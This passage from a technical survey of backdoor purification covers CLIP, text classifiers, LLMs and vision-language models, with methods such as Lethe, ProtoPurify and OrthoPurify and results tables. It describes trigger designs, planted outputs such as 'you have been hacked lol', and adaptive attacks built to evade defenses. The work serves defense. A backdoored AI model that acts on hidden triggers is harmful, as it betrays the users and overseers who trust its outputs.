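| Trigger | Data for purification | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% |
| BadNets, striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% |
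| BadNets, striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% |
| Blended, watermark | 250,000 real pairs | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| Blended, watermark | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 49.5% | 5.9% |
| Blended, watermark | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 49.3% | 5.2% |

Synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor but lowered ImageNet accuracy by another four to seven points. A defender can make a similar trade with real data by raising PAR's threshold, but the trade was less favorable here. Raising the threshold to 2.3 lowered accuracy by about two points and reduced the striped patch's ASR only to 40.6%.

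Synthetic data look more attractive for caption retrieval than for classification, at least on this model. For the striped patch, clean retrieval on COCO was 69.5% after purification with real pairs and 71.0% with the same number of synthetic pairs. Singh and colleagues suggest that SynthCLIP's better captions may be the reason.

### Changing the prompt or subtracting the backdoor

Prompt tuning avoids retraining the encoders. CLIP normally compares an image with a caption such as "a photo of a gun". Prompt tuning replaces "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from data and keeps the class name. In tests on CLIP, it has reduced average ASR to below 1%, with clean accuracy close to that of PAR or CleanCLIP.

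When the learned vectors are only in the captions, the image encoder doesn't change, so it still produces the same vector for a triggered photograph. The defense then protects someone who classifies images with the new prompts, but not someone who searches for similar images, writes ordinary captions or attaches the image encoder to another model. This is a serious limit for a checkpoint that others will reuse. Other versions put the learned vectors in the image encoder. Singh and colleagues cite one of these but say that no code was available, so their comparison with PAR doesn't include it.

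Weight arithmetic does change the checkpoint. In its usual form, someone fine-tunes a copy of a model on one behavior, treats the change in the weights as a description of that behavior, and subtracts it from the original model:

W_new = W − α (W_tuned − W)

For a backdoor, W_tuned would be the weights after further training on triggered images paired with the attacker's target, and α sets how much of the resulting weight change to subtract. This works only if that change affects little besides the backdoor.

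*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that knowledge of the trigger is separable from clean knowledge in CLIP's weights. Its method keeps clean accuracy high and needs about a hundredth as much data as existing CLIP defenses that rely on clean data. The CleanCLIP and PAR experiments used 100,000 to 250,000 pairs, so a hundredth would be 1,000 to 2,500 examples.

Separable weights are compatible with the entanglement that Li and colleagues found in the output vectors of encoders trained without captions. In those encoders, the attack relies on the target class's real features. Falsified captions let CLIP associate the trigger with the target directly, which could leave a backdoor that is easier to isolate.

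The subtraction also requires the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* estimates it with trigger inversion, so the small amount of data helps only if the estimate is close to the real trigger.

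## Language models and vision-language models

Language models write their own answers, whereas CLIP chooses among captions that a user supplies. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding whether a language model's answer counts as a successful attack.

### Words, grammar and style as triggers

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four text triggers on models that classify short texts, such as film reviews. The text version of BadNets inserts a rare string such as "cf". AddSent inserts a fixed sentence, "I watch this 3D movie". HiddenKiller rephrases the text so that it opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible. The last two triggers contain no fixed word that a defender could search for.

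ONION, a filter that deletes words that seem out of place, left an attack success rate (ASR) of 39% for the rare string on BERT. The ASR was 84% for the biblical style, 91% for the grammatical trigger and 94% for the fixed sentence, whose individual words look ordinary.

Attacks on larger models can use trigger conditions that are even harder to isolate. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several. CBA activates only when trigger words appear in different parts of the same prompt. VPI is triggered by a topic, such as a particular politician, and makes the model behave as if the prompt contained an extra instruction from the attacker. DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation.

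A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. The trigger for a backdoor can be any of the image patterns described earlier, such as a patch or a warp, and the harmful output can be any text.

### Scoring a written answer

The metrics used for image classifiers also work for text classification, since the model still chooses from a fixed list of labels. With only two labels, however, a model that guesses at random has an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels.

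The simplest way to judge whether a backdoor attack has succeeded on open-ended answers is to look for a fixed phrase. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make a model write "you have been hacked lol". They count an attack as successful if the answer contains that phrase, in capitals or not. Anyone can repeat this test exactly, but a purified model would pass it even if it only left out "lol" or described every triggered image with gibberish. The researchers show some normal captions for triggered images, but they measure answer quality only on clean images, so they have no equivalent of recovered accuracy.

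Harmful advice has no fixed wording, so two studies with different rules for what counts as harmful can report different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same answers. In the chat experiments by Chen and colleagues, a defense succeeds if the model refuses a harmful request. One of their test questions is which car is easiest to steal, and someone has to decide whether a vague or partly useful answer counts as harmful. Success is easier to judge for their code-generation backdoor, which makes the model add a line that prints "pwned!".

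Clean performance also becomes harder to compare. Yang and colleagues score image captions with CIDEr, which rewards phrases that also appear in human-written captions and can exceed 100. Their backdoored LLaVA models mostly score around 120 and their Qwen3-VL models around 70, largely because Qwen3-VL writes longer captions than the human-written ones. The score is therefore useful for comparing one model before and after purification, but not for comparing the two models.

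When a model is already weak, the test can miss damage caused by purification. In the code experiment, the backdoored Llama-2 solved 21 of 164 programming problems (12.8%) before purification with Lethe and 19 (11.6%) afterward.

### Pruning attention heads

Some backdoored text models have attention heads that focus sharply on trigger words, so removing heads is a natural way to adapt pruning to language. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing which heads to remove. The experiments cover only BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and only one task, classifying film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative.

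Their gradient-based strategy gives each head h the score

I_h = sum over batches of ‖∂L/∂W_h‖

L is the loss on trusted reviews, and W_h is the matrix that produces the head's keys, the vectors that help determine where it directs attention. A low score means that small changes to those weights hardly affect the loss. The defender:

1. fine-tunes the suspect model on trusted reviews and calculates the scores;
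2. removes the lowest-scoring heads in steps until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then restores the most important heads from the last step;
3. removes the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tunes what is left.

A second strategy adds penalties on weight size. The layer-wise strategy removes the heads that vary least, cutting 20% of heads in early layers and up to 80% in later ones. Of the others, one removes heads at random and combines several pruned models, one uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose which heads to remove, and one removes the heads with the lowest measured uncertainty.

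The table gives the label flip rate (the percentage of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive), followed by clean accuracy, also in percent. PURE is an earlier head-pruning method.

| Method | HiddenKiller (grammar) | StyleBkd (style) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7 / 91.9 | 35.4 / 92.3 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4 / 91.5 | 28.2 / 91.3 |
| PURE | 34.5 / 91.6 | 29.5 / 91.7 |
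| Gradient-based | 31.7 / 91.6 | 30.3 / 91.3 |
| Gradient-based with penalties | 33.6 / 92.7 | 31.6 / 91.0 |
| Layer-wise | 37.4 / 92.6 | 33.0 / 92.5 |
| Random, combined | 37.5 / 92.4 | 32.3 / 92.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5 / 92.7 | 28.1 / 92.8 |
| Uncertainty | 37.4 / 92.6 | 29.5 / 92.6 |

Pruning added little to fine-tuning with a higher learning rate. The best pruning strategy beat this fine-tuning by 1.6 points against the grammatical trigger and by 0.1 against the style trigger, and the fine-tuning results had standard deviations of almost four points. The comparison also lacks a BERT model that never had a backdoor. Rewriting a review can make it harder to classify, so ordinary mistakes may account for part of the remaining 28% to 32%.

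Chapagain and colleagues present pruning as a defense that works without clean data, but all their strategies rely on 60,570 clean training reviews. Someone who downloads a model for a well-known task might have similar data, but someone who downloads a general chatbot probably doesn't know which task to collect data for.

Clean fine-tuning and pruning also did poorly on retrievers, the models that find documents for a language model to read. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found that both methods left large gaps between performance on clean and triggered questions. The gap is a suitable measure because an attacker may only want worse search results, and then there is no target output to count.

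A defender who has real inputs containing the trigger can do much better. Hu and colleagues' method, DUP, monitors a model in use and flags inputs that produce unusual activations. It then trains a LoRA adapter to move the model's predictions on those inputs away from the original ones, while keeping its predictions on trusted texts correct. On SST-2, in two models with about 3 billion weights, DUP left an ASR of at most 1.4% for all four triggers, with clean accuracy between 84% and 92%. But a user who has just downloaded a checkpoint has no triggered inputs to flag, and must run the backdoored model until some arrive.

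### Lethe: averaging with a clean model

Lethe is for a user who hands a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside company and gets back a fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor. The user still has the original weights and can afford to train on about 10% of the data. Lethe works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original model on this trusted data with LoRA, which gives a weaker but clean model.
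2. Average the weights of the clean model and the suspect one.
3. During use, add dictionary definitions of a few keywords to every prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

A simple version of the second step shows why it can work. Let θ₀ be the original weights, and suppose the company's training added a change a for the task and a change b for the backdoor. The user's own training adds a′. If the clean model has weight t in the average, the result is

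θ₀ + [t a′ + (1 − t) a] + (1 − t) b

Both models contribute to the task, but only one contributes to the backdoor, so b shrinks to 1 − t times its original size. If the backdoor needs most of b to override the normal answer, it stops working, though this isn't guaranteed because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Lethe averages along an arc by default instead of a straight line, but the two versions had the same overall score on Llama-2.

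Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The table shows results on SST-2 for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. Each cell lists ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent. CBA plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data, LWP trains it into the early layers, and the other three attacks edit the weights directly.

| Attack | No purification | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Lethe |
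|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 94.1 | 33.2 / 87.3 | 12.9 / 85.9 | 6.6 / 93.9 |
| LWP | 73.8 / 86.9 | 3.4 / 91.0 | 49.9 / 87.6 | 35.1 / 80.0 | 4.9 / 90.6 |
| BadEdit | 100 / 71.8 | 4.6 / 88.7 | 31.6 / 70.0 | 43.5 / 70.3 | 1.6 / 82.0 |
| ROME | 100 / 68.2 | 5.2 / 91.2 | 39.0 / 77.3 | 47.8 / 72.0 | 0.0 / 74.8 |
| MEMIT | 100 / 70.4 | 0.0 / 90.1 | 54.4 / 74.6 | 35.2 / 83.7 | 1.3 / 70.6 |

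Lethe was the only method in the table to bring the ASR below 7% for all five attacks. Plain fine-tuning did nothing against CBA, but it was arguably the better choice against the other four attacks, where it left an ASR of about 5% or less and higher clean accuracy than Lethe.

The small-gradient explanation fits part of this pattern. The three models with edited weights classified only about 70% of clean reviews correctly, so they had a lot to learn from trusted data, while the CBA model already scored 91%. But the LWP model started at 87%, and fine-tuning still cut its ASR from 73.8% to 3.4%, so accuracy before purification can't be the whole explanation. How the backdoor was inserted may also matter, although each attack also used its own trigger.

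In chat, Lethe reduced the DTBA attack's success rate from 38% to 8% on Llama-2 and from 75% to 16% on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion weights. Fine-pruning, an older method, reduced it to 3.5% on Llama-2 but raised it to 85% on DeepSeek-R1, so an older method that works on one language model may fail on another.

Most of Lethe's effect comes from averaging. On Llama-2 with a CBA backdoor and a dataset of emotional messages, averaging alone cut ASR from 100% to 12.9%, while the dictionary definitions alone cut it only to 98.2%. Using both cut it to 3.1%. The definitions don't change the checkpoint, so anyone who receives the averaged model without them gets less protection.

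An attacker who knows about the averaging can subtract a clean model from the backdoored one in advance. Lethe still reduced ASR to 9–15% on the five models. It also barely changed the accuracy of two models without a backdoor.

The main comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, using the clean model by itself. A pretrained language model may need only a little data to learn a task like judging film reviews. If the clean model is nearly as accurate as the averaged one, the user can discard the suspect checkpoint. Lethe is more useful when the suspect model learned something from the company's training that the clean model can't learn from the user's 10% of the data.

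A user with one downloaded checkpoint may be able to find the original model, since many developers who release fine-tuned checkpoints name the public model they started from. Clean examples of the right task can be harder to get. If the original model already contains the backdoor, both models in the average have it, so there is no reason to expect averaging to weaken it.

### ProtoPurify: comparing a model with known attacks

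ProtoPurify replaces trusted data for the task with a collection of simulated attacks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, who include most of the Lethe team, designed it for a service that purifies models for many customers. It has four stages:

1. For each simulated attack, train two copies of the same base model, one on clean data and one with a backdoor. Subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get a backdoor vector, which should contain little of the ordinary task training.
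2. Average the vectors from each dataset into a prototype. Choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect model's change from the base model.
3. Measure this similarity layer by layer, find the layer where it first rises sharply, and leave the layers below it alone.
4. In the remaining layers, shrink the parts of the suspect model's change that resemble the prototype.

For the last stage, ProtoPurify splits the change in each weight matrix into simple components:

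ΔW = Σ λ_i a_i b_iᵀ

Each component reads one pattern, b_i, from the layer's input and writes another, a_i, to its output, with strength λ_i. If P is the matching part of the prototype, the component's backdoor score is

c_i = |a_iᵀ P b_i|

Components that score far above the matrix's average lose 90% to 100% of their strength.

ProtoPurify was tested on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B against four attacks, using five text-classification datasets. It purified each model without using any prototypes made from that model's dataset. Against CBA on SST-2, ProtoPurify lowered Llama3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 4.4% and its clean accuracy from 95.7% to 91.3%. Fine-tuning lowered ASR to 9.9% but reduced clean accuracy to 58.1%. NAD left ASR at 49.6%.

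ProtoPurify's full results are weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in clean performance. In the classification tests, only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, attack and dataset ended with an ASR below 10%, and the highest was 33.1%. Clean accuracy fell by almost ten points in one case. Some older methods also did well in some tests. On the emotion dataset with the VPI attack, BEEAR, which looks for the backdoor's effect on a model's internal vectors, left Llama3-8B with an ASR of 12.8% and a clean accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 11.7% and 86.1% for ProtoPurify.

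In the same tests, Lethe did much worse than in its original evaluation. On Llama3-8B, it left ASR at 57.8% against CBA on SST-2 and at 85.8% against BadNets on a dataset of paired questions. The models differ from those in the original study, which may explain some of the gap. Lethe may also have had less suitable trusted data, because ProtoPurify's setting assumes that the defender has none for the task.

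ProtoPurify depends on how well the simulated attacks match the real one. The researchers built one set of prototypes from ten backdoor vectors with the right type of trigger and another from ten random vectors:

| Attack and dataset | ASR, random vectors | ASR, matching vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CBA, emotion | 37.2% | 6.7% |
| CBA, SST-2 | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| BadEdit, emotion | 24.7% | 11.6% |
| BadEdit, SST-2 | 31.9% | 8.2% |

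In the main tests, each prototype used 50 vectors, which improves the chance that some match. But the simulated attacks appear to be the same four used in the classification tests, so the classification tests mostly measure transfer to a new dataset. The simulated triggers were all inserted words, in various positions, whereas VPI responds to a topic. VPI also survived purification best, with an average attack success rate of 17.4%, compared with 9.3% to 11.8% for the other three attacks.

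The chat experiments are better evidence of how well the defense works against unfamiliar attacks. In these experiments, prototypes made from classification tasks reduced the ASR of DTBA from 59.5% to 8.5% on Llama3-8B and from 77.0% to 6.0% on Mistral-7B. They also reduced the ASR of AutoPoison, another attack on chat models, to 8.0% or less on both models.

The component scores may explain why attention-head pruning achieved so little. In models with a CBA backdoor, the average score was higher than in clean models by 0.107 in the MLPs but by only 0.004 in the attention layers. If BERT's backdoors are similar, removing heads leaves most of the backdoor in place. BadEdit raised the scores by about the same amount in both, so the pattern doesn't hold for all backdoors.

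ProtoPurify requires the base model's original weights and dozens of simulated backdoors built on that model, which a user with a single checkpoint is unlikely to have. A service could create the simulated backdoors once for each popular base model and then purify a submitted checkpoint in five to ten minutes. It would still miss a backdoor in the base model itself, because every calculation starts from the difference between the suspect model and that base.

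### Image defenses on vision-language models

Many vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a small adapter converts these into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. Developers often fine-tune only the adapter for a new task, which gives an attacker a convenient place to put a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues planted backdoors this way in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 3,000 training examples, 10% to 30% of them poisoned. They modified four older removal methods to work on the adapter. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning used 1,000 trusted examples, ANP used 500 (128 on Qwen3-VL), and CLP used none. Their own method, OrthoPurify, used 64. The table gives ASR in percent, followed by the CIDEr score on clean images.

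| Method | LLaVA, BadNets | LLaVA, Blended | LLaVA, WaNet | Qwen3-VL, BadNets | Qwen3-VL, Blended | Qwen3-VL, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 99.4 / 121.5 | 97.9 / 130.0 | 98.6 / 121.5 | 99.8 / 70.9 | 95.7 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.4 / 134.6 | 93.2 / 137.2 | 96.3 / 129.8 | 59.0 / 71.3 | 19.3 / 49.9 | 4.9 / 68.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.6 / 129.1 | 86.9 / 128.9 | 52.3 / 126.9 | 96.9 / 69.7 | 55.1 / 55.7 | 1.2 / 64.1 |
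| ANP | 74.2 / 123.8 | 86.0 / 122.0 | 81.6 / 124.5 | 99.8 / 71.1 | 95.7 / 71.4 | 99.8 / 76.9 |
| CLP | 59.8 / 115.8 | 51.8 / 122.2 | 26.2 / 120.4 | 100 / 71.2 | 96.3 / 57.3 | 99.2 / 55.5 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 / 125.9 | 0 / 131.8 | 0 / 126.2 | 0 / 71.6 | 0 / 70.0 | 0 / 69.8 |

The older methods sometimes worked very well. Fine-pruning removed the BadNets backdoor from LLaVA and nearly removed WaNet from Qwen3-VL without much harm to the captions. On visual question answering, it reduced the ASR of two of the six attacks on Qwen3-VL to zero, while the clean-answer score rose by about one point in one case and fell by about one point in the other. But it left BadNets with an ASR of 96.9% in the Qwen3-VL captioning model, and a user who doesn't know which attack was used can't predict whether fine-pruning will work.

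Fine-tuning LLaVA improved its captions but barely affected these three backdoors. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL could remove a backdoor, but it greatly reduced performance on clean inputs. In the question-answering test with the Blended attack, the attack success rate fell to 0.2%, and the score for clean answers fell from 83.6% to 8.7%.

ANP's results on Qwen3-VL may partly reflect its settings. It did not change the attack success rate for any of the six captioning attacks, but the researchers had reduced its trusted data to save computation. The experiment shows that a straightforward adaptation of ANP fails here, though a more careful one might still work.

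### OrthoPurify: removing suspicious directions

OrthoPurify looks for parts of the adapter's training that ordinary training would not have produced. It needs the adapter's original public weights and a few trusted examples, and treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the suspect change, ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the original weights on the trusted examples for eight steps and calculate this change too.
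3. Find the ten main input directions of each change, which are the patterns in a layer's input that the change responds to most strongly.
4. Compare the two sets and mark any suspect direction that lies more than 50 degrees away from the clean set.
5. Remove the marked directions from the suspect change.

The comparison uses principal angles, which measure how much two sets of directions overlap. For example, two walls that meet at a right angle share the vertical direction, so their first principal angle is zero. Their second is 90 degrees because their horizontal directions are perpendicular. If the columns of V and V′ are the main directions of the suspect and clean changes, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of VᵀV′.

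In LLaVA, most of the angles between a backdoored model and a fully trained clean one were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70 for each of the six attacks. Collecting the marked directions in a matrix D, OrthoPurify calculates

W_new = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

OrthoPurify marks directions by comparing the suspect training with clean training. It then removes only the response to those directions that the suspect training added, and leaves the original weights intact. It does not need the trigger, unlike the edit that removed a backdoor direction from the residual stream.

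Eight steps are far too few to train a good adapter, but the method needs only the directions in which clean training moves the weights. After two steps, the marked directions already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found from a fully trained clean model.

OrthoPurify reduced ASR to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Each figure comes from 512 test images, so a true rate of about half a percent could go unnoticed. Clean performance usually stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was 8.8 points, for LLaVA's question answering under the VLOOD attack, which hides the attacker's phrase inside an otherwise normal answer.

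A control experiment supports the choice of directions. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random from the ten main ones, average ASR stayed between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions most similar to clean training left four of the six backdoors at least partly working and harmed the captions more. However, the marked directions alone produced only a low ASR, so the backdoor also relies on what the adapter learned for its normal task.

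The trusted examples don't have to match the attacker's training data. The researchers repeated the test on LLaVA with examples from other sources, and ASR was zero every time. Caption quality depended more on the match:

| Source of the trusted examples | BadNets, CIDEr before → after | TrojVLM, CIDEr before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (same source) | 121.5 → 125.9 | 107.7 → 130.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (other images) | 121.5 → 111.8 | 107.7 → 122.4 |
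| Shortened COCO captions | 121.5 → 112.0 | 107.7 → 121.2 |
| VQAv2 (questions with short answers) | 121.5 → 119.3 | 107.7 → 108.6 |

TrojVLM, another attack, inserts the phrase into a normal caption. Its captions improved with every source, probably because the attack had damaged them. For BadNets, mismatched examples lowered scores by two to ten points. Clean training on different data moves the weights in somewhat different directions, so OrthoPurify may treat the effects of useful training as a backdoor.

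An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean training. ASR then remained above 91% at the usual 50-degree threshold, unless the attacker enforced this closeness so strongly that the backdoor failed even without the defense. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees brought ASR back to zero with little effect on the captions. Defenders might therefore do better to start with a lower threshold, although the researchers tested this only with BadNets on LLaVA.

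OrthoPurify doesn't require a separate adapter. When Yang and colleagues planted two backdoors by fine-tuning all 7 billion weights of LLaVA, the method again reduced ASR from 100% to zero for both. For an attack on the image encoder alone, it reduced ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%. On a CLIP image model with a BadNets backdoor, ASR fell from 95.3% to zero, with ImageNet accuracy unchanged at about 71%. These results are much better than those of CleanCLIP or PAR against most triggers, but OrthoPurify uses the weights from before the attack and those methods don't.

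Of the three methods, OrthoPurify requires the least from a user with one downloaded checkpoint. It uses 64 captioned images, which are easy to find, and took 46 seconds on one graphics card. The user does need to know exactly which public model the checkpoint came from and to trust that model. The researchers didn't test a backdoor already in the public weights, but the formula implies that it would survive, since OrthoPurify removes only what later training added.

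## How much trusted data purification needs, and of what kind

The usual trusted set is 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images, or 250 per class, from the same distribution that the model learned. For the original CLIP, 5% of the 400 million training pairs would be 20 million, and checking each by hand for five seconds would take one person almost 14 years of full-time work. A budget of 500 images, with which some methods already did much worse on a ViT-B/16, would be too small to include one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

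Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, tested four defenses with 1% of ImageNet, which is about 12,800 images or 13 per class. The model was a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that could send an image to any of the 1,000 classes, using a different patch for each. They stopped each defense once it had reduced clean accuracy by 2%. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 80.1% to 70.3% when the attacker had poisoned 2,000 images, but by only 0.2 points with 8,000 poisoned images. Fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and NAD did about as badly. Completely removing the 2,000-image backdoor by fine-tuning took about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images.

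A backdoor with a single target can be easier to remove. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also gave defenders 1% of ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate of BadNets and WaNet to zero, but clean accuracy fell by five or six points. The Blended attack still worked 99.5% of the time.

The amount of trusted data needed to purify a large model depends more on what the method does with the data than on any fixed percentage of the training set. CleanCLIP and PAR used 100,000 to 250,000 image-text pairs, less than 0.1% of CLIP's training data, and OrthoPurify used 64 examples.

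### What the data are for

Purification methods use trusted data to preserve the model's normal ability, identify which parts of the model matter, and guide the search for a trigger. Many use it for more than one of these purposes.

When trusted data are scarce, the model's ability usually suffers before backdoor removal does, because nothing else in the training preserves it. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) introduced SAU and tested it on a BadNets backdoor with different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 90.2% with 2,500 images, 83.0% with 500, 67.9% with 50 and 51.4% with 10. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 3% in every test except the one with 10 images, where it reached 14.4%. A defender with 50 images would have disabled the backdoor but lost about a quarter of the model's accuracy.

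Pruning methods need data to tell useful neurons from suspicious ones. With one image per class, many normal neurons have nothing to respond to, so they are as inactive as backdoor neurons. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) gives this as the reason the attack success rate after fine-pruning fluctuated so much in that setting. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* reports a similar problem with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), whose changes to the neurons no longer made a backdoored network favor the attacker's target class when only ten images were available.

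The fewer images a trigger search has, the more changes unrelated to the backdoor will work on all of them. The table shows how well three methods removed a BadNets backdoor from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. AWM, the method proposed in the same paper, combines a trigger search with a mask on every weight. Each cell gives ASR followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. The researchers count an ASR near 10% as complete removal, since a clean model would put about a tenth of the images in any one class.

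| Trusted images | I-BAU | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.3 / 86.4 | 10.2 / 85.6 | 10.5 / 86.9 |
| 500 | 35.6 / 84.9 | 11.2 / 83.4 | 12.1 / 83.6 |
| 100 | 97.8 / 78.8 | 11.4 / 81.5 | 11.1 / 83.6 |
| 50 | 98.9 / 73.8 | 11.2 / 81.1 | 11.4 / 80.5 |
| 10 | 97.3 / 60.2 | 32.8 / 60.4 | 9.0 / 76.5 |

I-BAU failed with 100 images, although its original evaluation reported that 100 could be enough. AWM removed the backdoor with one image per class, but accuracy fell from 87.8% to 76.5%. So a method may need much more data to preserve the model's accuracy than to remove the backdoor.

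Detecting a backdoor can also take little data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that its trigger search was right more than 80% of the time with ten clean images per class, and that accuracy leveled off above about 25 per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 25 per class would be 25,000 images.

### Trusted data that can't be trusted

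A few poisoned images in the trusted set can undo a defense. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) tested two methods for removing a BadNets backdoor, giving each 1,000 trusted traffic-sign images and then replacing some with poisoned ones. I-BAU left an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.6% when all the images were clean and 81.8% when eight were poisoned. Neural Cleanse was less sensitive, but 30 poisoned images raised the ASR it left from 18.8% to 62.7%.

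Poisoned images strengthen the link between trigger and label that both methods try to break. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is harmed more because it adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, so a random sample of 1,000 training images would contain about 50 poisoned ones, well above either number.

Checking images by hand doesn't reliably remove poisoned ones. People were good at spotting images with wrong labels but missed some. When the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels correct, people chose clean images hardly better than chance. META-SIFT divides a suspect dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, and it picked out a fully clean subset under a wide range of attacks. It was built for someone who has the poisoned training set, but a user could also try it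 on a public dataset before trusting the data.

Public datasets need to be checked for backdoors before they are used for purification. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and shows that a popular OpenCLIP model had learned it. Purifying that model with unfiltered CC3M would train it on the same backdoor again. The paper's detector looks for images whose vectors have unusually few close neighbors, and can scan a dataset of this size in 15 minutes on four graphics cards.

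Untampered data can also preserve a backdoor. Lee and colleagues designed an attack around a pattern that already occurs in a few percent of natural images, such as a certain appearance of the bottom-right corner. The attacker changes only the labels of those images, and later pastes the pattern into any image to trigger the backdoor.

Lee and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate the backdoored ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images. This almost eliminated four ordinary backdoors, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 97.7% to at most 0.8%. Their own backdoor kept an ASR of about 96%, because clean images contain its trigger. Its ASR was also 95% to 100% when the new network learned from COCO photographs or computer-generated pictures. The backdoor disappeared when they used 50 ImageNet classes that excluded the target class, but a network trained that way may be unlikely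 to predict the missing class anyway.

### Data from outside the training distribution

The most direct study of what kind of data purification needs is *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its "auxiliary data" are what other papers call trusted data. The researchers compared five kinds, each as large as 5% of the training set:

- seen images, the clean part of the data that the model had trained on;
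- reserved images, which came from the same dataset but which the model had never seen;
- images with altered brightness;
- synthetic images from a generative model;
- external images, which were ImageNet photographs selected and shrunk to match CIFAR-10.

The study purified two convolutional networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and used external images only for CIFAR-10. It tested seven defenses (ANP, NPD, NAD, SAU, FT-SAM, feature shift tuning and plain fine-tuning) against seven attacks, each with 10% of the training data poisoned. It included no transformer, contrastive encoder or language model, and so no large pretrained model.

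The table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, after purification. The number after each arrow is the accuracy with Guided Input Calibration, the correction the researchers propose.

| Method | Reserved | Brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0 → 89.7 | 86.9 → 88.9 | 88.4 → 89.5 | 82.7 → 86.5 |
| NPD | 87.9 → 89.0 | 87.6 → 89.5 | 87.3 → 88.7 | 84.3 → 86.1 |
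| Fine-tuning | 88.7 → 89.1 | 88.2 → 88.6 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 76.4 → 85.1 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 → 90.3 | 89.7 → 89.9 | 87.8 → 90.0 | 79.7 → 87.0 |
| Feature shift tuning | 86.5 → 87.4 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 85.0 → 86.4 | 77.6 → 84.4 |
| SAU | 86.8 → 87.0 | 87.6 → 88.6 | 88.5 → 88.7 | 79.9 → 84.0 |

Without the correction, accuracy was 3.5 to 12.3 points lower with external images than with reserved ones. ANP and NPD, which change few of the model's weights, lost less accuracy than plain fine-tuning. Synthetic images reduced accuracy much less. Seen images, which aren't in the table, preserved accuracy best.

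In these results, the loss from using outside data is almost entirely in clean accuracy, and ASR was at most 3.3% in every case. The abstract describes the loss more broadly, saying that outside data "significantly degrade the defensive performance." Unfamiliar data sometimes helped remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on seen images did poorly against the Blended attack, and unseen images worked better, probably because they moved the weights farther from the backdoored starting point. This fits the small-gradient explanation, since a model makes larger errors on images it hasn't fitted.

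The damage was far greater on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After FT-SAM with synthetic images, a network with a BadNets backdoor had a clean accuracy of 15.4%, compared with nearly 58% in BackdoorBench for a network of the same type without a backdoor.

### Guided Input Calibration

Guided Input Calibration (GIC) changes the trusted images before purification so that they look more familiar to the model. The defender doesn't need any original training data, because the backdoored model itself serves as the guide. GIC looks for a transformation g that solves

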